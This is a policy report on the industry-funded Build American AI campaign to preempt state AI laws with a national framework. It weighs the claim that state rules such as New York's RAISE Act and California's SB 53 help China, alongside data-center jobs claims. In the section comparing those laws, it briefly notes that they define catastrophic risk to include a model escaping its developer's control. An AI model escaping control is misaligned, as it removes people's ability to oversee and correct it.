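# Build American AI and Nathan Leamer on beating China in the AI race

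## Who Build American AI and Nathan Leamer are, and what they want

Build American AI is a nonprofit that campaigns for a single national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Its executive director is Nathan Leamer, a technology policy consultant. The nonprofit is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must disclose its donors. Build American AI wants Congress to replace differing state AI laws with one set of federal rules, and it argues that the United States otherwise risks losing its lead in AI to China. Its backers include investors in AI companies and the president of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. These backers have a commercial interest in the rules the group wants.

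### Nathan Leamer

Leamer came to AI from telecommunications policy. He worked as a legislative aide on Capitol Hill and as a policy adviser to Ajit Pai, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission during Donald Trump's first term. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that Leamer was also vice president of public affairs at Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm, and is a director of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy nonprofit that one watchdog has traced to the Koch political network. By early 2025 he was running his own consulting firm, Fixed Gear Strategies.

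Leamer was already using competition with China as an argument in February 2025, six months before Leading the Future existed. His Washington Examiner article, *America must lead in AI innovation to counter China*, responded to DeepSeek, a Chinese startup that had just released models that, by his account, matched those of OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek said it had done so with far less computing power and without the latest American chips. Some commentators concluded that AI progress no longer needed huge computing resources, but Leamer thought they had missed the point. He wrote that DeepSeek's engineers had found an unusual way to use Nvidia's hardware because their circumstances forced them to, while American companies had invested so much in Nvidia's chips and software that trying anything else had become too expensive.

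Leamer's remedy was a larger and more varied infrastructure. He argued that rival countries would not stop building advanced AI, so the United States "has no choice other than to try to stay ahead of them". He wrote that AI would be "the foundation of economic and military power" in the coming decades. He wrote little about regulation in the article. He praised Trump for ordering a review of the Biden administration's AI policies, which Leamer called piecemeal and potentially harmful, but he did not mention state law.

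On March 14, 2025, Leamer answered a federal request for comments on the planned AI Action Plan on behalf of a body called the Digital First Project. *Comment to the Record on the Development of an AI Action Plan* (Leamer, 2025) again put infrastructure first, as the way to secure long-term American leadership. After taking his present post, he kept to the theme in *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*. The Daily Wire, which published it, identified him as executive director of Build American AI. He was therefore making the China argument before he took the job, which added a particular target, the state legislatures.

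### Leading the Future and its money

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, named its supporters as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the AI search company Perplexity and the angel investor Ron Conway. Two political operatives, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, lead Leading the Future. Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose success in the 2024 elections Leading the Future hoped to repeat. Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and is chief executive of Targeted Victory, Leamer's former employer.

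According to the network's founding press release, Leading the Future and its affiliates would fight policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", hold back innovation, or keep the public from sharing in what AI can offer. They would also oppose politicians in either party who support such policies.

Build American AI followed later in 2025. The super PAC, Leading the Future, works on elections and reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission, while the nonprofit runs advertising on issues. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* described the nonprofit's purpose as promoting the industry's legislative program in Congress and the states. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may campaign on issues and need not name its donors publicly, which is why critics call it a "dark money" group.

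The super PAC, Leading the Future, depends heavily on a16z, according to its filings. The firm and its co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave all of the $25 million the super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Leading the Future said at the time that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. It ended the second quarter with $31.5 million in hand, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. By early September its affiliates had spent more than $28 million on congressional candidates, by Moore's count.

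The public knows only the sums that Build American AI, the nonprofit, chooses to announce. In November 2025 it opened a $10 million campaign of television, digital and social media advertising. Leamer told CNBC that the campaign would press Washington for "a uniform national approach to AI", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. On August 31, 2026 the nonprofit said it had about $50 million in cash, more than the super PAC had reported two months earlier. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that figure and the nonprofit's plans to campaign for data centers, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and to form its own super PAC, Building the Future, to back or oppose state and federal candidates.

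The source of the $50 million is unclear. The transfers that Axios listed from Leading the Future's filings for the first half of 2026 total $33 million, all to other political committees. In text messages to the news site Transformer in May 2026, Leamer wrote that "four separate entities" funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He added that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal with Moffatt and Vlasto, who "run LTF which funds my crew". Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* contrasts these messages with OpenAI's insistence that Brockman gave in a personal capacity. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman, its president, but without a public list of donors, outsiders can't check whether he was.

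Public First Action, an opposing group that advocates AI safety and transparency rules, is also a 501(c)(4) that need not publish its donors. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and has its own commercial stake in how Congress regulates AI, has disclosed giving it $20 million.

### What preemption means

The policy that Build American AI wants depends on preemption, the power of federal law to override state law on the same subject. Congress can use this power narrowly or broadly. Suppose a federal statute required AI developers to report serious incidents within fifteen days, and a state wanted reports within five. A federal ceiling would block the state's stricter deadline, while a federal floor would allow it and override only weaker state rules. Under a moratorium, Congress would bar states from regulating AI for some years, whether or not it had written any rules of its own.

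The network asks for a national framework, a single set of federal rules that would replace some or all state rules. Moffatt and Vlasto have said it should create American jobs and protect "the safety of users, families, and communities". They also favor light regulation, which is a separate demand because a federal law could override every state's rules and still be strict. A federal minimum that states could exceed would not give the campaign what it asks for, because companies would still face different requirements in different states.

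The campaign calls the current state-by-state regulation of AI a patchwork. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bills cover a wide range of subjects, and only some concern the safety of the most advanced models.

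### The attempts at preemption in 2025 and 2026

The first serious attempt to block state AI regulation came in the first half of 2025, before Leading the Future existed, when the House passed a version of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main budget package, that included a ten-year moratorium on such regulation. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, and its advocates in the Senate already tied it to China. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a paper supporting a revised version, warned of an "unworkable patchwork" of state laws and a serious risk that the United States would cede its dominance to China unless Congress acted soon. Senators of both parties objected to the moratorium, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the bill.

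Republicans tried again in November to block states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. One plan was to attach a moratorium to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Trump wrote on social media that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." Build American AI began its $10 million campaign the following week, but no statute resulted.

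On December 11, 2025, Trump turned to executive action instead, signing Executive Order 14365. It directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in a federal broadband program. Build American AI applauded the order. An order of this kind does not repeal any state law, but it can send government lawyers to court and withhold federal money from states that pass certain laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group opposed to preemption, wrote that month that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast described his view in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

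The White House then asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which the order could not create, in a legislative framework of recommendations dated March 20, 2026. CCIA welcomed the framework, while EPIC said it offered little protection. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning to them.

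The most important work in Congress has been bipartisan. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that it had to be, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) covered the draft and a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the same project, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

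The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their protections for minors, their rules for the businesses and people who use AI, and control over their own purchasing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the principle as matching preemption to the functions that the federal government takes on. For example, the bill would let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

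As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law preempting state AI rules. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline that changes its preemption clause to a floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. The full text is not yet public. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the change could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Build American AI wants both, and the federal standard is arguably the less important of the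 two.

### The argument in outline

Build American AI's case for preemption joins a claim about the world to a claim about American law. Taken from Leamer's writing and the network's own statements, it runs as follows:

1. Leadership in AI decides economic and military power. Leamer made this claim in the Washington Examiner, and a16z's head of government affairs made a similar one when the super PAC began, warning that bad policy would put the country's economic strength and national security at risk.
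2. China is close behind. Leamer's evidence in early 2025 was DeepSeek, which had caught up with the American leaders despite US limits on chip sales.
3. Differing state rules slow American firms. Moffatt and Vlasto count "a patchwork of regulation" among the aims of the forces that want to slow AI down.
4. Congress should therefore replace the state rules with one national framework.

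## The claim that state AI laws help China

Build American AI's case depends on the claim that differing state rules slow American firms enough to affect the AI race with China. Leading the Future, the super PAC, has made this argument about New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which covers frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Its leaders told CNBC that an earlier version of the bill was typical of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would hold the country back and "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", according to Global Relay's *NY passes landmark AI law to ensure safety of advanced models*. The super PAC says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, Fortune (2026) reported.

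Leamer was milder on state rules. He called for "a uniform national approach to AI" and, in that call, made no claim about RAISE or China. Josh Vlasto, the super PAC's co-leader, put the choice more starkly in an interview for Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025), asking who should control the development of AI: "The United States or China?"

Leading the Future also campaigned against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored RAISE, when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the group spent $8 million against him, while Anthropic-backed and other groups spent $19 million for him. Leading the Future's spending included an ad that warned of a "chaotic patchwork," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Bores lost the Democratic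 primary on June 23, 2026 by about 5,000 votes, The Information reported, and the winner, Micah Lasher, pledged to pursue the same AI regulation.

A law like RAISE would help China win only if its duties raised developers' costs or delayed their models, the delay was large compared with the American lead, and Chinese developers were free of similar burdens. Leading the Future's statement to CNBC asserts that such laws help China without explaining why. Policy analysts who favor preemption give fuller reasoning.

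### The case for the claim

Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, counted about a thousand AI bills in roughly the first four months of 2025, nearly all of them in the states. They argued that many of these bills use open-ended terms, such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk", which firms would have to interpret state by state. They used RAISE as their example. The bill at the time called for a yearly inspection by an outside auditor, so if a handful of states copied it, developers could face different auditors testing them on different measures. Frazier and Thierer also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a Senate committee that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow his company down.

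They expected the costs to fall hardest on small firms. A large company can pay lawyers to help it comply with many state laws, while a startup or an open-source project often cannot. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, made a similar point in 2024 when he signed the state's AI law and asked Congress to override it.

R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* added that a large state's rules can affect customers in every other state, because a developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. R Street, a free-market think tank, counted more than 240 pending AI bills in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois, roughly a quarter of the national total. It also cited a survey that found 57 definitions of AI and automated decision systems in state proposals. As a precedent, it pointed to the internet, which grew rapidly after Congress overrode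 conflicting state rules on telecommunications and online taxes in the 1990s.

Adam Thierer of R Street made this argument to Congress. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, he said a patchwork of state laws would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot" just as the race with China was starting. Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future's main funder, has published a legal version of the argument. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that many state AI bills impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the benefits inside it. The firm invests in companies that would have to bear those costs.

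The bill counts overstate the burden. Only about one in nine of the AI bills that states considered in 2025 became law, and some of the bills would help the industry. Frazier and Thierer themselves praised proposals in Montana and New Hampshire to protect a "right to compute". The argument about large states is also hard to reconcile with the argument about a patchwork. If California's rules become the national standard in practice, developers face one set of rules rather than fifty. People elsewhere can fairly object that they did not elect California's legislature, but that objection is about who makes the rules, not the cost of complying with conflicting laws.

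### What New York and California require

RAISE changed substantially after Leading the Future attacked it. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban could have kept a model off the market, which makes the super PAC's warning about slower progress easier to understand. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the penalties by 90%, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. She signed the act in December 2025.

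The amended act closely follows California's SB 53, the first law in the country on frontier models. Both laws target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

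The table below lists what one large developer must do in each state. Its sources are the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the text of the California law, and the Future of Privacy Forum for California's penalties and start date.

| | New York: RAISE as amended | California: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Training with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Same |
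| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | More than $500 million in the previous year | Same |
| Published framework | How the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, with a yearly review | Same |
| Report on each new model | At or before release | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in the same emergency |
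| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Registration | A statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register | $1 million per violation |
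| Start date | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

The fines are small for companies of this size. At the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and a $3 million penalty is 0.6 percent. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, they would be 0.01 and 0.03 percent. A company that failed to register in New York for a year would owe $365,000 in daily penalties, plus any unpaid fees. Repeated violations would add up, and compliance also takes staff and legal advice, but the penalties alone could hardly change a leading developer's position against a Chinese rival.

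Neither law requires a developer to get state approval before releasing a model. The developer must publish its report no later than the release, and the documents that companies already issue with new models count if they contain the required information. Both legislatures noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Under the laws, a state can now seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. That could make a company more cautious about releasing a model, though the company writes the framework itself.

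The argument about small firms does not fit these two laws well, because the laws reach only a handful of companies. The duties begin when a company trains a model above the computing threshold. Developers below the revenue threshold are exempt from most of those duties, though they must still publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that only three models, from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the computing threshold as of May 2026. The true number is probably higher, since developers often keep their training figures private, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) also lists Anthropic among the companies that must register.

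Two of those firms, OpenAI and Anthropic, welcomed RAISE. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that a single federal standard would be best but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Neither company is neutral, since both can afford to comply and would gain if the rules reassured their customers. Still, a few months after Altman warned Congress that a patchwork would slow OpenAI down, the company endorsed the second state law on frontier models.

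New York's requirements may grow because the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including new reporting duties. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, when Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the office opened its registration portal and the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A kill switch requirement would go well beyond publishing documents and could revive some of the objections to the earlier bill.

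### Whether the state laws form a patchwork

State laws on frontier models have so far converged. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found that New York's RAISE Act "harmonizes directly" with California's SB 53 and copies much of its text. They concluded that developers did not yet face the large extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted. Both states can also let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if one appears.

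The law firm Wiley reads the same facts differently. Its alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, calls RAISE "another unique state standard" and points to the gap between New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15 days. A developer can handle that gap with little extra work. The two laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, so a company that prepares its report in time for New York can send much the same report to California. However, the shorter deadline means engineers may have to write to a regulator while they are still finding out what went wrong.

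Illinois is a better example for critics of state regulation. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027 and requires outside evaluation. The signed version of RAISE does not, and California requires developers only to describe how they use outside evaluators. Frazier and Thierer's worry about auditors came true in one state, though not the one they named. A pending Michigan bill would impose a similar duty. If several states adopted this duty with different tests, developers would face the problem Frazier and Thierer described. A shared test would cost developers much less.

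Not all conservative analysts object to this kind of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, reviewed all three states' laws in October and called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly. CSIS found that the European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws, so an American developer that sells in Europe has to do much of what the states require anyway.

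Supporters of preemption reply that frontier laws are a small part of the problem. Colorado's 2024 law, SB24-205, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, rather than with catastrophic risk. Polis wrote that it would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". A deployer can be any business that uses such a system, so a law of this kind covers far more firms than RAISE does, many of them small. Lawmakers from more than 45 states had joined a group to coordinate similar bills. They wanted uniform rules, but Frazier and Thierer thought the bills' vague terms would still cause confusion.

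This is a good argument for a national law on AI discrimination, but its connection to the race with China is indirect. Colorado's law would not have slowed the training of a frontier model. At most, it would have slowed the use of AI by employers, lenders and other businesses. That could matter too, because spreading AI through the economy is a large part of China's strategy.

### The size and causes of the American lead

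The United States is still ahead. In April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's best models trailed American frontier models "by several months or more", based on a range of industry benchmarks (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings Institution). The estimate is rough because the gap varies with the task, but it can be compared with any delay that state laws might cause.

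Suppose the lead is six months and state paperwork delays every American release by one week. The lead would shrink by about 4 percent. It would shrink further with each new model only if the paperwork also delayed work on the next one. To erase the lead, a law would have to delay releases by months or slow research. The release ban in the earlier version of RAISE might have caused such a delay for a particular model, but the reports the final law requires are unlikely to.

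Chan attributes the gap mainly to computing power and money. US export controls keep the best AI chips from Chinese developers, who also have less capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or roughly nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

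Chinese developers have stayed close despite this disadvantage. They have designed models that need less computing power, and Chan thinks smuggled chips and rented computers abroad have probably helped. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented large distillation campaigns against their models. Chan supports action to stop these campaigns but does not think they fully explain China's progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far. China also has a great deal of research talent. Chan says Chinese researchers' share at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reached as much as half in 2022.

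None of these causes depends much on American state law. Chan did name weaknesses at home that Congress could fix, saying the country needs more electricity for data centers, stronger open models that anyone can download, and more computing power for university researchers. The call for electricity is close to what Leamer asked for in early 2025, when he put infrastructure ahead of regulation. The call for open models is relevant to the cheap Chinese models that he has since treated as the main threat. Chan also told the committee that policy on AI risks was still "largely underdeveloped" and mostly in the hands of private companies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety rules are holding back American developers.

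### China's own rules

China also regulates its AI developers. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, uphold "core socialist values", and not produce content that undermines state power or national unity. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

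These rules are heavier than New York's in one respect, because they give the state a say in what a model may tell its users, while RAISE requires a large developer to publish its own account of a model's risks. Beijing's main concern in these measures is political control, and New York's is catastrophic accidents and misuse. The Chinese measures also exempt research that does not reach the public, so a company can train a model without going through them. Supporters of preemption do have a fair point that China's binding AI rules apply nationwide, so companies there don't have to follow a different set in each province.

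### Evidence on the effect of state laws

Advocates of preemption, including R Street and Frazier and Thierer, have not estimated how many weeks of delay state laws cause or how much they reduce the American lead. Their critics also rely on judgment. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, written the day after Trump's December 2025 executive order, found "little evidence to date" that state laws were significantly affecting the pace of AI development. A direct test would compare developers' costs or release dates before and after a law took effect, but SB 53 has applied for only eleven months and RAISE has not yet taken effect.

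In the same commentary, Aalok Mehta argued that the attack on state laws could itself weaken American leadership. Many Americans distrust AI, and Mehta expected that removing state protections before Congress replaced them would deepen that distrust and slow adoption, while China was investing heavily in adoption and seeing promising results. He added that the federal government could not credibly ask other countries to align their AI rules without a law of its own to offer. That would hurt American companies abroad, where differing national rules can also raise costs and keep them out of markets. These effects are as hard to measure as the ones the network warns about.

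Mehta nevertheless accepted part of the network's argument. He noted that differing state privacy laws already impose a significant burden, especially on small businesses and startups, and expected the same problem to grow in AI. He called preemption "a worthwhile goal" if it came with a federal law, and thought Congress should draw on what the states had learned when it wrote that law.

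## The appeal to voters on jobs and national security

In May 2026 Leamer described the AI race as a "two-front war". On one front, the industry has to persuade Americans that AI will bring them jobs. On the other, the United States has to build data centers and the power supply to run them, and write rules that other countries follow. Data centers matter on both fronts, but Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) cited an Annenberg survey in which 61 percent of Americans, and 54 percent of Republicans, opposed a new one in their community.

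### Leamer's case for reindustrialization

Leamer argues that AI will bring industry back to middle America. His main example, in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, 2026), is Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX. He wrote that the site had more than 5,000 construction workers and paid electricians about $35 an hour, nearly double what local homebuilders could offer. The city's development corporation projected a regional impact of $4 billion, and Leamer expected five more Stargate sites to create over 25,000 on-site jobs. Nationally, he wrote, direct employment in the data center industry grew by more than half from 2017 to 2023, and each direct job supported more than six others. The president of OpenAI, one of the Stargate partners, is a major backer of Leamer's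 network.

In the article, Leamer also widened the campaign's demand for preemption. He applied the word "patchwork" to state moratoriums on data centers and local zoning as well as AI laws, and he asked Congress to override "contradictory state rules" and protect permitting from activists. Zoning governs how a town's land is used, which is very different from the reporting duties of a frontier model developer.

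### The data center campaign

Build American AI announced its data center campaign for Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin on August 31, 2026. It disclosed its cash on hand but not a budget for the campaign. Axios reported that the group planned to pay for advertising, grassroots organizing, research, press outreach and public education, and to expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027.

Data centers were in dispute in all three states. In Kansas, KSHB reported that Ty Masterson, the Republican candidate for governor, stood by a law with tax incentives for data centers. The Democrat, Cindy Holscher, had supported the law but now wanted a statewide moratorium. Data centers were an issue in Ohio's Senate race, and OpenAI was planning a large one in central Ohio. OpenAI also planned a $15 billion site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, Moore reported. NOTUS's *Data Centers Are Defining the Wisconsin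 Governor's Race* cited a July poll in which more than three-quarters of Wisconsin voters said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, up from 55 percent the previous October. Only 5 percent called data centers their most important issue.

The campaign's message was softer than Leamer's article. The campaign said that construction "must benefit communities first" and praised Texas for making data center companies pay for what they consume. Texas, one of the group's model states, had also adopted a limited version of the delay that Leamer condemned elsewhere when Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid approvals until an audit was done. President Trump wrote more bluntly on the day of the launch that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor".

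Build American AI's advertising combines appeals to jobs and patriotism with a case for federal preemption of state AI laws. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026), a critical account, describes ads declaring that "America must lead the AI race" and others promising "a more inclusive economy". Many asked people to sign a letter to Congress calling for a national AI plan with a unified approach and more investment in the grid and chipmaking. One ad said innovation "grinds to a halt" when AI rules vary between states, a much stronger claim than the evidence on state laws supports.

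Build American AI's name also appears on at least one paid influencer post, which was labeled as an ad, according to Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026. The investigation traced tracking links on X to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. It found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns and more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid, most of whom did not say so. Urban Legend has many clients with conflicting aims, and nothing in the investigation ties Build American AI to the other campaigns, some of which promoted chip sales to China or attacked OpenAI as "woke".

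### How many jobs data centers bring

The best test of the local jobs claim is a study by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, summarized in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Using county employment data from 2003 to 2024 and about 1,500 data centers, they compared places that got a data center with places where a company had announced one and then canceled it. Companies tend to build in places that are already growing, so a comparison with ordinary counties would overstate the effect of data centers by including growth that would have happened anyway.

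They found that employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over the first decade after a large data center opened, and telecommunications employment by 43 percent. These sectors are small in most counties, so a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. The comparison group had only 52 canceled projects. The data end before most of the giant AI sites opened, so the estimate may be too low for a place like Abilene. It also covers only local employment, so it can't show whether each direct job supports six others nationwide.

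Microsoft's project in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, shows that building a data center can employ many more people than running one. Long and Kim (2024) reported that Microsoft originally planned a $3.3 billion data center, expected to bring roughly 2,000 jobs, on a site once meant for a Foxconn factory. Microsoft has since raised its investment there above $7 billion. In September 2025 the company said that construction had employed more than 3,000 people at its peak, and that the first data center would have about 500 permanent staff, rising to about 800 when a second opened. With 800 staff, the investment comes to nearly $9 million per permanent job. Eight hundred jobs would still be several times the gain that Bahar and Wright found in a typical county.

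Build American AI has said of the people who build data centers that "their jobs are not temporary". This can be true for an electrician who moves from site to site while the boom lasts. It is much less true for the town, which loses most of the workers when construction ends. Tax revenue may be the more lasting local benefit. The investor Gavin Baker, who defends data centers, points to Quincy, Washington, where they make up more than half of the property-tax base. But states give some tax revenue back, as Virginia did through a sales-tax exemption for data centers that cost it an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025.

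The national construction figures are better for Leamer. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published by Fortune in December 2026, reported that Goldman Sachs estimated construction work tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend. Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. The difference between the two numbers is not AI's net effect on jobs, because the construction figure is an estimate of current employment, while the layoffs add up over more than three years and some of those people have found other work. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the layoff count excludes workers they never hired.

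Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers across the economy, but the gains and losses fall on different people. CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* contrasts construction workers, who are in high demand, with paralegals, junior analysts and insurance adjusters, whose routine work AI can do. Jobs wiring data centers are little help to graduates who can't find a first office job.

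This makes the network's task harder, because the network wants people to use AI more as well as accept data centers. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reports that Leading the Future believes wider use counters "AI-doomer" sentiment. Leading the Future's own online poll of registered voters in May found that 52 percent expected AI to have a positive impact and 36 percent a negative one. Gallup asked people aged 14 to 29 a different question and found that only 18 percent felt hopeful about AI.

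### The security claims

Leamer's security argument contains separate claims about military strength, economic dependence and global rules, and he offers different amounts of evidence for each.

Leamer supports his claims about military strength with figures on construction and electricity. China had 3.96 billion kilowatts of generating capacity at the end of March 2026, 15.5 percent more than a year earlier, and he expects its data center capacity to nearly double to 60 gigawatts by 2030. Local governments there cut electricity bills by up to half for AI data centers that use Chinese chips. These figures are evidence that China can build quickly, but none of them concerns weapons, intelligence or any other military use of AI. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), gives the general premise independent support. It argues that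 AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

The largest American technology companies will reportedly spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly two-thirds of the almost $1 trillion to be spent worldwide. That share makes it hard to defend one of Leamer's main claims, that every server farm the United States doesn't build in Texas or Virginia "is one China gets to build first". Chinese companies are not waiting for sites that Americans reject. By Leamer's own figures, 60 gigawatts would be only about 1.5 percent of China's present generating capacity, so electricity is unlikely to be holding back its data centers. Advanced chips are scarcer there because of US export controls. If a Wisconsin town turns down a data center, the company will probably look for another site in the United States or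 an allied country.

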